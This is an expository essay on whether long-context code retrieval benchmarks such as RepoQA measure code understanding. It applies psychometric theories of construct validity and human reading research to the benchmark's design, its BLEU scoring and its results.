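# Construct validity and long-context code benchmarks: do retrieval tests measure code understanding?

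## Tests, constructs and validity: the background

Long-context code benchmarks are standard tests of how well a language model works with a large body of code. In one common design, which the benchmark RepoQA follows, the model receives about 16,000 tokens (the chunks in which a model reads text) of code from a software project. It also receives a plain-English description of what one function does. A function is a block of code that does one job, such as sorting a list. The model has to find the function and write it out. If it succeeds in 90 out of 100 trials, its developer reports a score of 90 percent as a measure of how well the model understands code.

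Such a report conflates four things: the task, the score, the behaviour that the task elicits, and code understanding. The task is to find one function and reproduce it. The score is the share of trials in which the model's output matched the right function. The behaviour is whatever the model does to produce that output. It might work out what each function does and compare the result with the description, or it might pick the function whose wording looks most like the description. Code understanding is an ability that nobody observes directly and that a reader infers from the score.

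Psychologists call an ability or attribute of this kind a construct. Construct validity is how far evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, have argued about both ideas since the 1950s, nearly always in the context of tests taken by people.

### Tokens, context windows and the needle test

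A token is often a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens. Windows have grown quickly. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) described 100,000 tokens as enough for hundreds of pages of technical documentation. A few months later, *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (2023), by the programmer Simon Willison, put the newer model's 200,000 tokens at around 500 pages. At that rate, the 16,000 tokens of the code test would fill about 40 pages. By August 2025, Anthropic was offering a million-token window in a public beta (Willison, 2025).

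The size of a context window is only the amount of text a model can take in, and the model may still overlook a sentence well within that limit. In 2023, Greg Kamradt published code for a simple test of this, *Needle In A Haystack*. The tester places a random fact or statement (the needle) in a long document (the haystack), asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats the trial with different needle depths and document lengths. According to Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, the first runs tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco. The slides for the GPT-4 run, *LLM Context Length Testing*, describe trials at 15 depths for each of 15 document lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with a second round at the longer lengths. In long documents, GPT-4's recall began to decline when the fact was between 10 and 50 percent of the way down.

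Kamradt claimed only that the test measures retrieval from the input, and LOOM-Scope's *NIAH*, the page for the test in a later evaluation toolkit, also classifies it as a retrieval test. It is an easy one. The search-software company Chroma points out that the original question and needle share wording, so a model can succeed by matching words, and models now score close to perfect. The larger claim, that such a test measures understanding, came in when benchmark designers kept the layout but replaced the document with code and the sentence about a sandwich with a function. Whether that change makes it a test of understanding depends on which construct the new test measures.

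### Constructs and nomological networks

When Cronbach and Meehl wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), psychologists had two accepted ways to validate a test. They could correlate its scores with a criterion, an outcome the tester cares about, such as later success in a job. Or they could define a universe of content, such as the words a pupil ought to be able to spell, and show that the test items sample it fairly. Neither method works for an attribute like anxiety or creativity, because there is no outcome or list of contents that everyone accepts as the attribute itself. Code understanding has the same problem. Fixing a bug is good evidence of understanding, but people can fix bugs by luck and can fail to fix bugs in code they understand well.

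Cronbach and Meehl proposed that in such cases a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears. They called this set of laws a nomological network. The laws may relate observable quantities to each other, constructs to observables, or constructs to each other. For a construct to be scientific, at least some of the laws in its network must involve observables. Learning more about a construct means adding connections to its network or making the existing ones more definite.

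Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two measures have no linear relation.) The correlation alone supports using X to predict sweating, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might equally well measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add further imaginary findings. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Of four diagnostic groups, patients in an anxiety state have the highest average score and psychopathic personalities the lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Anxiety fits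 all of these findings, including the near-zero correlations.

A network for code understanding would have to include predictions of the same sort. One might expect a model that understands a function to predict its output for a given input, to notice when a small edit changes that output, and to do both without relying much on helpful variable names. If one of these predictions fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. A researcher who revises the network then needs new data to test it, since otherwise any result could be explained away.

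Cronbach and Meehl were wary of summing up construct validity in one number, but they showed how to put limits on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance (the differences between scores) that two measures have in common. If theorists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the reliable variance in the creativity test is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, 36 percent is a tentative lower bound on the relevant part. The true share seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent, a range they expected further studies to narrow.

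### Validity as an argument

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick (1995) developed this idea into a general theory in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, because the score depends on the people who took the test and the setting as well as on the items. He therefore treated content, criteria and constructs as sources of evidence for a single judgment, rather than as separate kinds of validity that a tester can choose between. That judgment is about how well the evidence supports an interpretation of the score and whether it weakens rival interpretations. The same score of 90 percent can therefore be good evidence that a model finds functions from descriptions but poor evidence that it understands code.

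Michael Kane turned this into a procedure, described in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013). The tester writes down every inference from the responses to the final conclusion, along with its assumptions, and then checks whether the chain is complete and each inference and assumption is plausible. Kane distinguishes inferences of scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. In the code test, scoring marks the model's output right or wrong, and it assumes that the matching rule accepts correct functions and rejects incorrect ones. Generalization extends the result from these 100 functions to similar ones in projects the benchmark left out. Extrapolation goes from finding functions to understanding code, and a decision might be to let the model maintain a company's software. Most of the doubt about retrieval benchmarks concerns the extrapolation, and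 careful scoring cannot make up for a weakness there.

Writing out an argument does not guarantee that it is the right one. Messick makes this point about an earlier example of Kane's, a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions behind the test, but none covered the use of a total score, which lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another that the course may also require.

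### Validity as causation

Denny Borsboom thinks this whole tradition answers the wrong question. His doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, sets two conditions for a valid test: the attribute exists, and variations in the attribute cause variations in the outcome of the measurement. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the same account in a journal article. On this view, validity is a property that a test either has or lacks, much as truth is a property of a statement, and validation is the activity of finding out whether the test has it. The correlations and expert reviews that fill the literature belong to validation. Borsboom thinks Messick's definition confuses the property with a judgment about it.

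Borsboom makes two main arguments against nomological networks. The first is that psychology has no networks tight enough to single out one attribute. If intelligence is whatever rises with general knowledge and falls with criminal behaviour, many other attributes also fit the description. The second is that a network can match the data even if the attribute does not exist. He cannot see how a test could measure attitudes towards nuclear energy if there were no such things as attitudes. He also objects to any account that rests on correlation alone, because correlation is symmetrical and measurement runs only from the world to the instrument.

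Borsboom admits that the causal claim is hard to prove or refute, and he does not object to the methods other psychometricians use to test it. He still treats the match between network and data as a useful sign that something is right or wrong, but he denies that validity consists in that match. Cronbach and Meehl were closer to his view than this suggests. They asked which constructs "account for" the variance in a test, and they valued experiments in which the researcher changes the attribute and observes the score. Borsboom himself notes that their article allows a realist reading as well as a positivist one.

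On the causal account, the code test is valid for code understanding only if models differ in some real property that deserves that name, and those differences cause the differences in their scores. If one model outscores another only because it is better at matching words, the test is not valid for understanding, even if its scores correlate closely with those of other tests. Psychometricians developed both the causal and the argument-based accounts for human test-takers, and which of them suits language models is in dispute.

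### The processes behind an item and the correlations of its score

In 1983 Susan Embretson, who had earlier published as Whitely, distinguished construct representation from nomothetic span, a distinction that is useful whichever theory one prefers. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge used to solve an item, while nomothetic span concerns how the test score correlates with measures outside the test. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, a study of computer-written number puzzles, explains the distinction.

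Researchers study construct representation by varying the features of items and modelling the effect on difficulty. If a number series is hard because the solver has to keep several rules in mind, adding a rule should make it harder by a predictable amount. For the code test, a researcher could vary the number of functions in the input that behave almost like the target, or reword the description so that it shares fewer words with the code, and see where errors rise. Studying nomothetic span requires many test-takers and several tests. A researcher could collect the scores of thirty models, for example, and check whether those that do well at finding functions also do well at repairing them.

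Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Thirty models might rank in the same order on both tests because the larger ones are better at nearly everything, even if the items require quite different processes. The correlation would not reveal that difference, though an experiment on the items could. Researchers may also know exactly how models solve an item without knowing whether the ability matters anywhere else.

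### Construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance

Messick names two threats to construct validity and holds that both are present in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. A benchmark underrepresents code understanding, under nearly any definition, if the model only has to find a function and copy it out, and never has to predict what the function returns for a particular input.

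Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can raise or lower scores. Messick's example of irrelevant easiness is a reading test with a passage that some pupils already know well. The same problem arises in a code benchmark that uses a popular open-source project from a model's training data. The model may recognise the description of a function and write it from memory, without using the 16,000 tokens it is given, and its score will then be too high as a measure of how well it handles unfamiliar code.

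Irrelevant difficulty can be just as large. Willison reports that Claude 2.1 scored 27 percent when Anthropic tested whether it could answer a question from a single sentence deep inside a long document. Anthropic then added one line to the end of the prompt, so that the model's answer began by introducing the most relevant sentence, and the score rose to 98 percent. The model had not changed, so the first score was well below the limit of its ability to retrieve.

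What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick warns that people will disagree about it. Skill in explaining mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Long-context code tests raise the same problem. Searching through 16,000 tokens is part of the ability to work in a large software project, but it is an extra burden in a test of whether a model knows what a piece of code does. A model that understands every function may still fail that test because its search fails. If a benchmark report uses "code understanding" for both constructs, readers can't tell which part of the score is contamination.

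### Sources of validity evidence

The usual checklist for validity evidence comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidance of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The latest edition, from 2014, follows Messick in treating validity as a single concept and describes five sources of evidence. Not every interpretation needs all five, but each claim within an interpretation needs its own evidence, however strong the evidence for the others.

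To evaluate **test content**, experts compare the items with the domain the test is meant to cover. They also look at the wording, format and scoring. For a code benchmark, they would first list what programmers do when they understand code. They would then check how much of the list the tasks cover, and whether the projects, programming languages and function lengths are typical of real work.

Evidence from **response processes** shows that test-takers reach their answers in the way the construct implies. Researchers can ask people to describe their thinking as they work, or record their eye movements and response times. With a model, researchers need to establish whether it compared what the functions do or only how they are worded. According to the Standards, however, the method does not matter when the claim is only that the test-taker solved the problem and several methods lead to a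 solution. Benchmark designers could fairly invoke this exception to claim that a model can find functions, but not that it understands code.

A test's **internal structure**, meaning the relations among its items, should fit the construct. If a benchmark presents code understanding as one ability, models that do well on its Python items should generally also do well on its Rust items. If the two sets rank models quite differently, an average over both doesn't describe performance on either. Researchers also look for individual items that function differently for groups of equal ability. High agreement among items isn't good in itself, because a hundred items that can all be solved with the same word-matching trick would agree very well. Cronbach and Meehl noted that high agreement can even lower validity.

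**Relations to other variables.** This heading covers three kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that use a different method. For example, models that score well at finding functions should also score well at predicting what functions return. Discriminant evidence is separation from measures of different constructs. If the code test ranks models exactly as the sandwich test does, plain retrieval becomes a serious rival explanation. Criterion evidence shows that the score predicts an outcome people care about, such as a correct repair to a faulty program. A repair that passes a project's automatic checks may still be wrong, so even a strong correlation with passing the checks may overstate how well the score predicts correct repairs.

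**Consequences of testing.** A company may choose a model for maintenance work because of its retrieval score and get bad repairs. Under the Standards, this counts against the interpretation of the score only if the harm comes from a fault in what the score measures, such as underrepresentation or irrelevant variance. Developers may also train their models for the benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a rule about coaching from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. Coaching leaves a test's validity intact if it improves the pupil's schoolwork along with the test score. If it improves only the score, the test was a poor measure. By the same rule, training a model to find functions does not harm the benchmark's validity if the model's repairs improve along with its score.

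The Standards also make test developers responsible for producing this evidence for the interpretations they propose. Anyone who interprets the scores in a new way must produce evidence for the new interpretation. Kamradt proposed his test as a measure of retrieval, so a developer or buyer who treats success at the same kind of task, with code in the haystack, as proof of understanding needs separate evidence for that claim.

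## Human readers: finding information and understanding text

Many reading tests ask people to find a fact on a page. Taking success as a sign that the reader understands the page is an extrapolation, in Kane's sense, much like assuming that a model understands code because it can find a function. Psychologists were testing the extrapolation about readers in the 1980s.

### Engineers, technicians and two kinds of reading

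Researchers usually measured reading comprehension by asking people to recall a text. But a lot of reading at work is done to find specific information, as when a technician opens a manual to get one number. Guthrie and Kirsch (1987), in *Distinctions Between Reading Comprehension and Locating Information in Text*, expected locating information to use different cognitive processes from comprehension. They also expected that people who did a lot of one would not necessarily do a lot of the other.

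They identified four reading tasks that 45 electronics engineers and technicians often performed, and simulated each with a set of test items. One task was to comprehend articles. The other three were to locate information in articles, in manuals and in schematics (circuit diagrams). Using articles for both comprehension and locating information helps show whether skill depends mainly on the kind of text or on the reader's goal. In the first case, people who do well on one article task should do well on the other. In the second, people who are good at locating facts in articles should also be good at locating them in schematics.

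Guthrie and Kirsch used factor analysis to find out. Factor analysis is a method for identifying a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations between tests. A test's loading on a factor is, in the simplest case, the correlation between the test and the factor. If a single factor explains why two tests correlate, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings on that factor.

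Suppose two comprehension tests correlate .64 with each other, two locating tests also correlate .64 with each other, and each comprehension test correlates only .13 with each locating test. Two factors can explain this pattern if each test has a loading of .8 on its own factor and the factors correlate about .20. Tests of the same kind then correlate .8 × .8 = .64, and tests of different kinds correlate .8 × .20 × .8, or about .13. One factor cannot explain the pattern, because loadings of .8 on a single factor would also make each comprehension test correlate .64 with each locating test. The calculation only groups the tests, and the researcher has to decide what each factor means.

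Guthrie and Kirsch analysed the engineers and the technicians separately and found the same two factors in both groups. One factor was comprehending articles, and the other combined the three locating tasks. The two factors correlated below .20, so they shared less than 4 percent of their variance, and how well these people understood articles predicted very little about how well they could find things in them.

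The results for reading habits were less consistent. For articles, how much people read to comprehend was separate from how much they read to locate information, but for schematics and manuals the two were indistinguishable. How much people read was not associated with their test performance in either group. Guthrie and Kirsch concluded that locating is a general process that people apply to prose, manuals and diagrams, and that models of prose reading lacked some components of this process. They described locating as a reading task that itself requires comprehension.

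A sample of 45 people is too small to estimate a correlation precisely. If the sample correlation is .20, the 95 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true correlation, runs from about −.10 to .47. Each of Guthrie and Kirsch's analyses used fewer than 45 people. With 22 people, the interval would run from roughly −.24 to .57. The two groups' results agree, which helps a little, but the true correlation among such workers could be zero or moderate.

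There are other reasons for caution. Everyone in the sample read technical material regularly, and correlations tend to shrink when the people tested have similar levels of ability. Only one of the four tasks tested comprehension, so anything peculiar to that task became part of the comprehension factor.

### The steps of a search

*Locating Information in Text* (Armbruster and Armstrong, 1992), a review of research on schoolchildren, describes two models of how readers locate information. In the first, by Guthrie and Mosenthal, the reader sets a goal, chooses which categories of information to inspect, decides on an order, extracts details, and repeats the process until the search succeeds. In the second, by Dreher, the reader also combines the extracted information with prior knowledge. For example, a technician who needs the maximum voltage of a component might go to the index, pick a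 chapter, read a figure from a table, realise that it belongs to a different component, and start again.

Choosing where to look can take a good deal of knowledge. In a study by Kobasigawa that Armbruster and Armstrong review, children had to suggest index words for finding out why China could not produce enough food even with many people working on farms. The fourth graders suggested only farming and food, which were already in the question. About a third of the eighth graders suggested others, such as population, soil and climate, and to think of climate a child has to know something about harvests.

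The same review also contains evidence that finding information and understanding text are not cleanly separate. Older and more proficient readers were better at most stages of a search. In one experiment, fourth graders saw a question and then a paragraph, and judged whether the paragraph contained the answer. The better readers were significantly more accurate. In other studies, good comprehenders were more likely to recognise which questions required looking back at the text.

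These findings are compatible with a low correlation among engineers. Children who are still learning to read differ widely in basic skill, and a child who struggles to read sentences will have trouble both finding information and understanding the text. Engineers and technicians have presumably passed that stage, so their scores can reflect other differences between them. The correlation between locating and comprehending may therefore depend on who takes the test.

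### What makes information hard to find

Irwin Kirsch continued this work with Peter Mosenthal, using data from a 1985 literacy survey of young American adults. They analysed 61 tasks based on 37 documents, such as forms, tables and charts, and tried to predict how many people would get each task right. Five features of the tasks and documents accounted for 89 percent of the variance in difficulty for the whole group, but only 56 percent for people with eight years of schooling or less.

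Kirsch, Jungeblut and Mosenthal (1998), in a chapter of *Adult Literacy in OECD Countries*, describe how this grew into a general account of difficulty. Two of its variables matter most for retrieval tests. The first is the type of match between the question and the text. A literal match uses the same words, a synonymous match uses different words for the same thing, and a harder match requires an inference. Matching also gets harder when the reader has to satisfy several conditions or combine several pieces of text. The second is the plausibility of distractors. A plausible distractor meets some but not all of the conditions in the question, and it causes the most difficulty when it is close to the right answer.

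Two questions about a newspaper article on a marathon swimmer illustrate both variables. To answer what she ate during the swim, the reader has to connect "ate" with a list that includes sandwiches and granola bars, and no other food appears in the article. This task has a difficulty of 209 on a scale from 0 to 500. The second task, with a difficulty of 253, is to find the age at which she began to swim competitively. The answer is 15, but her current age, 23, appears earlier in the article.

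Two questions about a wage statement come closer to a controlled comparison. Both require the reader to match two features, current and net pay in the first question and gross and year-to-date pay in the second. The researchers gave both questions the same codes for type of match and type of information, but judged that the second had more plausible distractors. The second question's difficulty was 275, compared with 224 for the first.

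Kirsch and colleagues then tested the account on 44 prose tasks from a survey for the US Department of Labor. Type of match, plausibility of distractors, abstractness of the requested information and a standard readability score together explained 82 percent of the variance in difficulty. With the other variables held constant, each step on the five-point distractor scale added about 21 points to a task's difficulty, and each step in type of match added about 18. Readability had no detectable effect of its own. The researchers fitted the equation to these tasks after the fact, so the 82 percent may overstate how well the variables would predict the difficulty of new tasks. Several surveys produced similar results, however, so the findings are unlikely to be due to chance.

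This is evidence of construct representation, in Embretson's sense, and it shows that "locating information" covers very different demands. In easy tasks, a reader can succeed by spotting a repeated word. In a harder task, the reader uses a dosage chart to find how much syrup to give a ten-year-old who weighs 50 pounds, which is below the chart's typical range for that age. To find the right number, the reader has to understand the chart well enough to work out that the dose depends on weight. Anyone who looks up the age instead gets it wrong.

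### Larger samples and a different split

The surveys that grew out of this work had far more test-takers than Guthrie and Kirsch's 1987 study, and they seem at first to contradict its result. Don Rock, in the same volume, analysed ten samples of between 1,194 and 3,343 adults from the International Adult Literacy Survey. The survey had one scale for prose and another for documents such as tables and forms, and the two factors correlated between .83 and .93. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) gives correlations of .86 to .94 between the same two scales in an American survey. The 1987 correlation was below .20, and sampling error alone could hardly explain the difference.

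The surveys' two scales, however, divide reading by kind of text, and both include locating tasks. The question about the swimmer's age, for example, is a locating task on the prose scale. Guthrie and Kirsch had found that locating in articles and locating in schematics belong to the same factor, so the two scales should correlate highly. The samples also covered whole populations, from people who could barely read to graduates, and Rock notes that a more varied sample inflates the correlations between factors. The surveys therefore show that literacy has a strong general component across a population, but they do not test whether locating and comprehending are separate skills.

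Even the division into prose and documents is in dispute. Rock found that three factors, including one for quantitative tasks, fitted the data much better than a single factor did. He calculated that it would take about 692 people to reject the single-factor model because the factors are so highly correlated; factors that correlate only .20 are much easier to tell apart. Blum, Goldstein and Guérin-Pace (2001), in *International Adult Literacy Survey (IALS)*, think correlations of around .9 do little to justify reporting three scales. *One Fish, Two Fish*, an article on measurement, argues that nobody has ever measured more than one kind of reading ability.

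Blum and colleagues also give a reason to distrust tests that appear to measure a single ability. The survey's designers dropped 12 of 114 trial items because the items did not fit the statistical model, which assumed one ability per scale. Items that fit badly often reveal a second ability. Removing them makes the remaining items more consistent with each other and the second ability harder to see.

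### Answering without the passage

Finding a fact requires looking at the text, but some comprehension tests do not require even that. Researchers can check for this by giving people the questions without the passages and comparing their scores with chance, which is 20 percent for questions with five options.

Keenan and Betjemann did this in 2006 with the third edition of the Gray Oral Reading Test, in which a pupil reads stories aloud and answers questions about them. Test-takers who had not read the stories did better than chance on 56 of the 65 questions. They answered about 16 of the questions correctly more than three quarters of the time. A question's difficulty without its story also predicted performance under normal conditions better than other measures of reading skill did.

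Children with a reading disorder did as well as other children on the questions that anyone could answer without the story, but worse on the questions that depended on it. A test meant to identify children who have trouble reading can therefore miss some of them if it has many questions of the first kind.

PAR, which sells the test, describes the comprehension questions in the fifth edition as completely revised and open-ended, and cites studies showing that answering them depends on the passage. Open-ended questions prevent people from picking the most sensible option, but someone who already knows the answer can still give it, so the evidence from trials matters more than the format.

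Adults can also answer many reading comprehension questions without the passages. In 2010, Coleman and colleagues gave questions from the Nelson-Denny Reading Test, without the passages, to 253 typical college students and 26 students at risk of a learning disability or attention disorder. The typical students got between 44 and 47 percent right, and the at-risk students 41 percent. Both groups did better on science questions than on humanities questions, as expected if they were using what they had learned at school. Without the passages, questions written to test interpretation were no harder than questions about explicit details, and on one form of the test they were easier.

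Prior ability also affects scores. When 115 other undergraduates took the same 38-question forms without the passages, those with high verbal scores on an intelligence test got 18 or 19 questions right, while those with average or lower scores got 13 or 14. Random guessing would give about 8. Vocabulary and general knowledge may therefore be a source of construct-irrelevant variance in the normal test, although an experiment without passages cannot show how much they contribute when the passages are there.

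Lee, Godwin and Drieghe (2024), in *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*, argue against dismissing the Nelson-Denny test. Students who answered without reading the passages scored only 44 to 47 percent, so the test must measure something besides general knowledge. Their title's "jingle fallacy" is the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. The Nelson-Denny uses only non-fiction, for which general knowledge is especially useful, while the other test they examined also uses fiction and single sentences. Keenan, Betjemann and Olson, in *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess*, likewise found that popular tests differ in how much they depend on decoding (turning print into words) and on understanding spoken language.

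The longest argument about answering reading questions without the passage concerned the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) found that undergraduates scored well above chance without the passages. Those who did best tended to have higher verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard in the normal exam. They concluded that the reading task substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension.

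Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin, of the testing organisation ETS, disagreed. According to Katz and Lautenschlager's reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Freedle and Kostin used 46 passage features and 19 question features to predict how hard each item was. The passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variance in difficulty, while the question features explained little. Their *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996) reanalyses several of the critical studies and examines how each item on a passage gives test-takers context for guessing the answers to the others.

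Both sides could be right about their own data. Katz and colleagues showed that a shortcut exists, but not that people take it when they have the passage. People may read the passage carefully when they have it and fall back on general knowledge when they don't. The same people could do well in both conditions because verbal ability helps with both. Freedle and Kostin's result explains why some questions are harder than others, but it does not show that a person who answered correctly needed the passage.

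### What the human evidence supports for machines

Guthrie and Kirsch's result shows that finding information and understanding text can be separate abilities in skilled human readers, but not that they are separate in language models. A correlation between factors describes how the members of one group of test-takers differ from each other, and among people it seems to change with the group's range of ability. We therefore cannot infer the correlation among language models from one measured in engineers or schoolchildren. The experimental methods are easier to transfer, because a researcher can reword a question, add a plausible distractor or withhold the text without assuming anything about how the test-taker reads. Experiments on models are needed to learn whether a model that can copy a function can also say what the function does when run, and whether it can answer without the repository.

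## What retrieval-style code tests ask a model to do

A reviewer has to define code understanding before judging whether a code test covers it. Researchers have studied how people understand programs since the 1970s, but few have defined the ability they were measuring. Wyrich (2023) reports in *Source Code Comprehension* that most experimenters define it only through their tasks. Wyrich considers this a threat to construct validity, because nobody can check whether a task covers an ability that its designer has not described.

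Wyrich defines code comprehension as both a person's intentional act of "inferring the meaning of source code" and the degree to which they succeed. The meaning has at least three dimensions: what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. Because the definition is about people, the word "intentional" fits a language model awkwardly. The three dimensions are easier to apply to a model because they describe what there is to know about the code.

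Two more parts of the construct come from research on software maintenance. In the 1980s, Littman and colleagues distinguished knowing what a program does from knowing how its components interact when it runs. In their study, which Wyrich summarises, programmers who systematically traced the flow of data between components were more successful at modifying the program than those who read only what they thought they needed. The international software quality standard ISO/IEC 25010 has a related concept, analysability, which includes how well someone can assess the impact of an intended change.

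A model that understands a piece of code should be able to work out what the code does when run, what it is for, how its parts depend on each other, and what a given change would break.

Experiments on people cover this list unevenly. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. In 33, people answered questions about the code, in 26 they worked out a program's output, and in 22 they summarised the code. Seven included finding a bug, and seven included recalling code. Only three included matching code with a diagram or with similar code, which is the category closest to a needle test. However, the review included only experiments in which people had to make sense of specific lines, so it would have left out most research on searching.

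Researchers also cannot assume that any one of these tasks can substitute for the others. Wyrich reports that few studies have compared common measures of code comprehension, and that the great majority of those studies found no correlation between the measures.

### How RepoQA works

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024) presented *RepoQA* as the first benchmark for long-context code understanding. They chose 50 repositories (collections of a project's files) from the code-hosting site GitHub, ten each in Python, C++, Java, TypeScript and Rust. All were popular projects with automatic tests or similar quality checks. The researchers took ten functions from each project, which gave 500 tasks.

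To spread the functions across a project, Liu and colleagues joined its source files into one long file, ordered by their dependencies. They cut this file into 64 equal chunks. From each chunk, they took the first function that had a unique name and was shorter than 2,000 bytes. They then drew ten of these functions at random.

OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote a description of each function's purpose, input, output and procedure. Liu and colleagues instructed it to leave out the names of the function and its variables, so that the task would not become a keyword search. They also told it to make the description specific enough to distinguish the function from others.

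The input starts with the instruction, followed by the 16,000 tokens of code, the description, and the instruction again. Across a project's ten tasks, the target's position moves from 10 percent of the way through the code to the end. The scoring program takes the first block of valid code in the model's answer and compares it with every function in the input. The model passes if the target is the function most similar to its answer, with a similarity of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

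### BLEU

The measure of similarity is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, developed to evaluate machine translation. It compares an output with a reference text by counting the short sequences of words they share. For each length from one to four words, the program calculates a precision, which is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. If the output repeats a sequence more often than the reference does, the extra repetitions don't count. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a penalty for short outputs:

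BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ for pairs, and so on. BP equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output. Without BP, an output of a few safe words could get a perfect score. Papineni (2002) describes the penalty as a way to prevent cheating. Liu and colleagues also use smoothing, which stops a short text from scoring zero just because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

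Similar wording is reasonable evidence of similar meaning in translation, but less so in code. Changing a single symbol can reverse what a function does, and two functions with very different wording can do exactly the same thing.

### One item, step by step

Suppose that the input comes from the software behind a website and contains this invented function:

```
def keep_valid(logins, now):
    return [x for x in logins if x.expiry > now]
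```

A function might take a list of logins and return those that have not expired. A description in RepoQA's format might give its purpose as discarding sign-ins that have run out. The input would be a collection of sign-in records and a time, the output would be the records still valid at that time, and the procedure would be to compare each record's end time with the given time.

The model has to match this description to one of the functions in the input and then copy that function. Only the matching step can require knowing what the code means, because the model can copy the function without knowing what the greater-than sign does.

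How much the model must understand to choose correctly depends on the other functions in the input. If they draw charts and send emails, the model only has to recognise that "sign-ins" and "logins" are the same thing. The choice is harder if the input also contains `keep_expired`, which is identical except that it returns expired logins. But the model could still choose correctly by noticing that "still good" is closer to "valid" than to "expired". It would have to read the comparison in the code only if both functions had uninformative names, such as `f1` and `f2`.

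The scoring rule rewards exact copying. Suppose that each name and symbol counts as one word, and ignore smoothing. If the model copies `keep_valid` but replaces `>` with `<=`, the function does the opposite of the original. The four precisions are 21/22, 19/21, 17/20 and 16/19, and BLEU is 0.89, so the answer passes unless another function in the input is closer to it. If the model instead writes a correct version of the function that builds the list with an ordinary loop, the precisions fall to 22/32, 15/31, 12/30 and 9/29, BLEU is 0.45, and the answer fails.

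Models that can copy at all probably reverse few comparisons, so the flaw may not affect many real scores. A strict rule also makes sense for checking whether a model retrieved a particular function, but it gives no credit to a model that shows in any other way that it knows what the function does.

### The case that the task requires understanding

Liu and colleagues argue that a model cannot find the right function in RepoQA unless it understands both the description and the code, whereas in an ordinary needle test it can retrieve the answer directly. RepoQA's descriptions hide the names, and the other functions come from the same project, so many of them probably deal with similar things. A model that finds the right function in 90 percent of these tasks is doing more than looking for a repeated word.

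The precaution against keyword search applies only to the description. The code that the model searches still contains the original names and, in the standard version, the comments (programmers' plain-English notes). In the terms that Kirsch and colleagues used for human readers, hiding the names in the description turns a literal match into a synonymous one, but the model may still not need to infer anything from the code.

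Human programmers also rely on names and comments, which psychologists call beacons, and experienced programmers seem to use them better than beginners do. Using them is therefore a legitimate way for a model to work with code. But an experimenter testing whether someone can follow the code itself has to remove them. Wyrich and colleagues found that 15 of the 95 experiments hid names and removed comments and other cues to force people to read line by line.

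Requiring each target to have a unique name may also make the task easier. Large projects often contain several functions that share a name but do slightly different things for different kinds of data. These would be among the hardest to tell apart, and RepoQA excludes them as targets.

RepoQA would underrepresent code understanding even if every item required the model to work out what a function does. None of its tasks require the model to identify how functions depend on each other, determine what a change would break, or predict a function's result for a particular input. The benchmark CRUXEval tests this last skill directly, and SemTrace tests it within longer code.

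Liu and colleagues define the score more cautiously than their title, *Evaluating Long Context Code Understanding*, suggests. They say it represents a model's "long-context code retrieval ability", a claim the test content supports well.

### Scores with and without comments

Liu and colleagues expected comments to help, because a comment may explain a function in much the same words as the description. They tested this by replacing all comments in the code with numbered placeholder comments, which kept the input the same length and the target in the same place. Most models did better without the original comments.

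| Model | Score with comments (%) | Score without comments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 90.0 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.4 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 48.4 | 75.4 |

GPT-4-Turbo gained 16.2 points, far more than expected by chance with 500 tasks. It rose from seventh to second among the 15 models for which Liu and colleagues report both scores. They suggest that models may understand code as well without comments, or even better.

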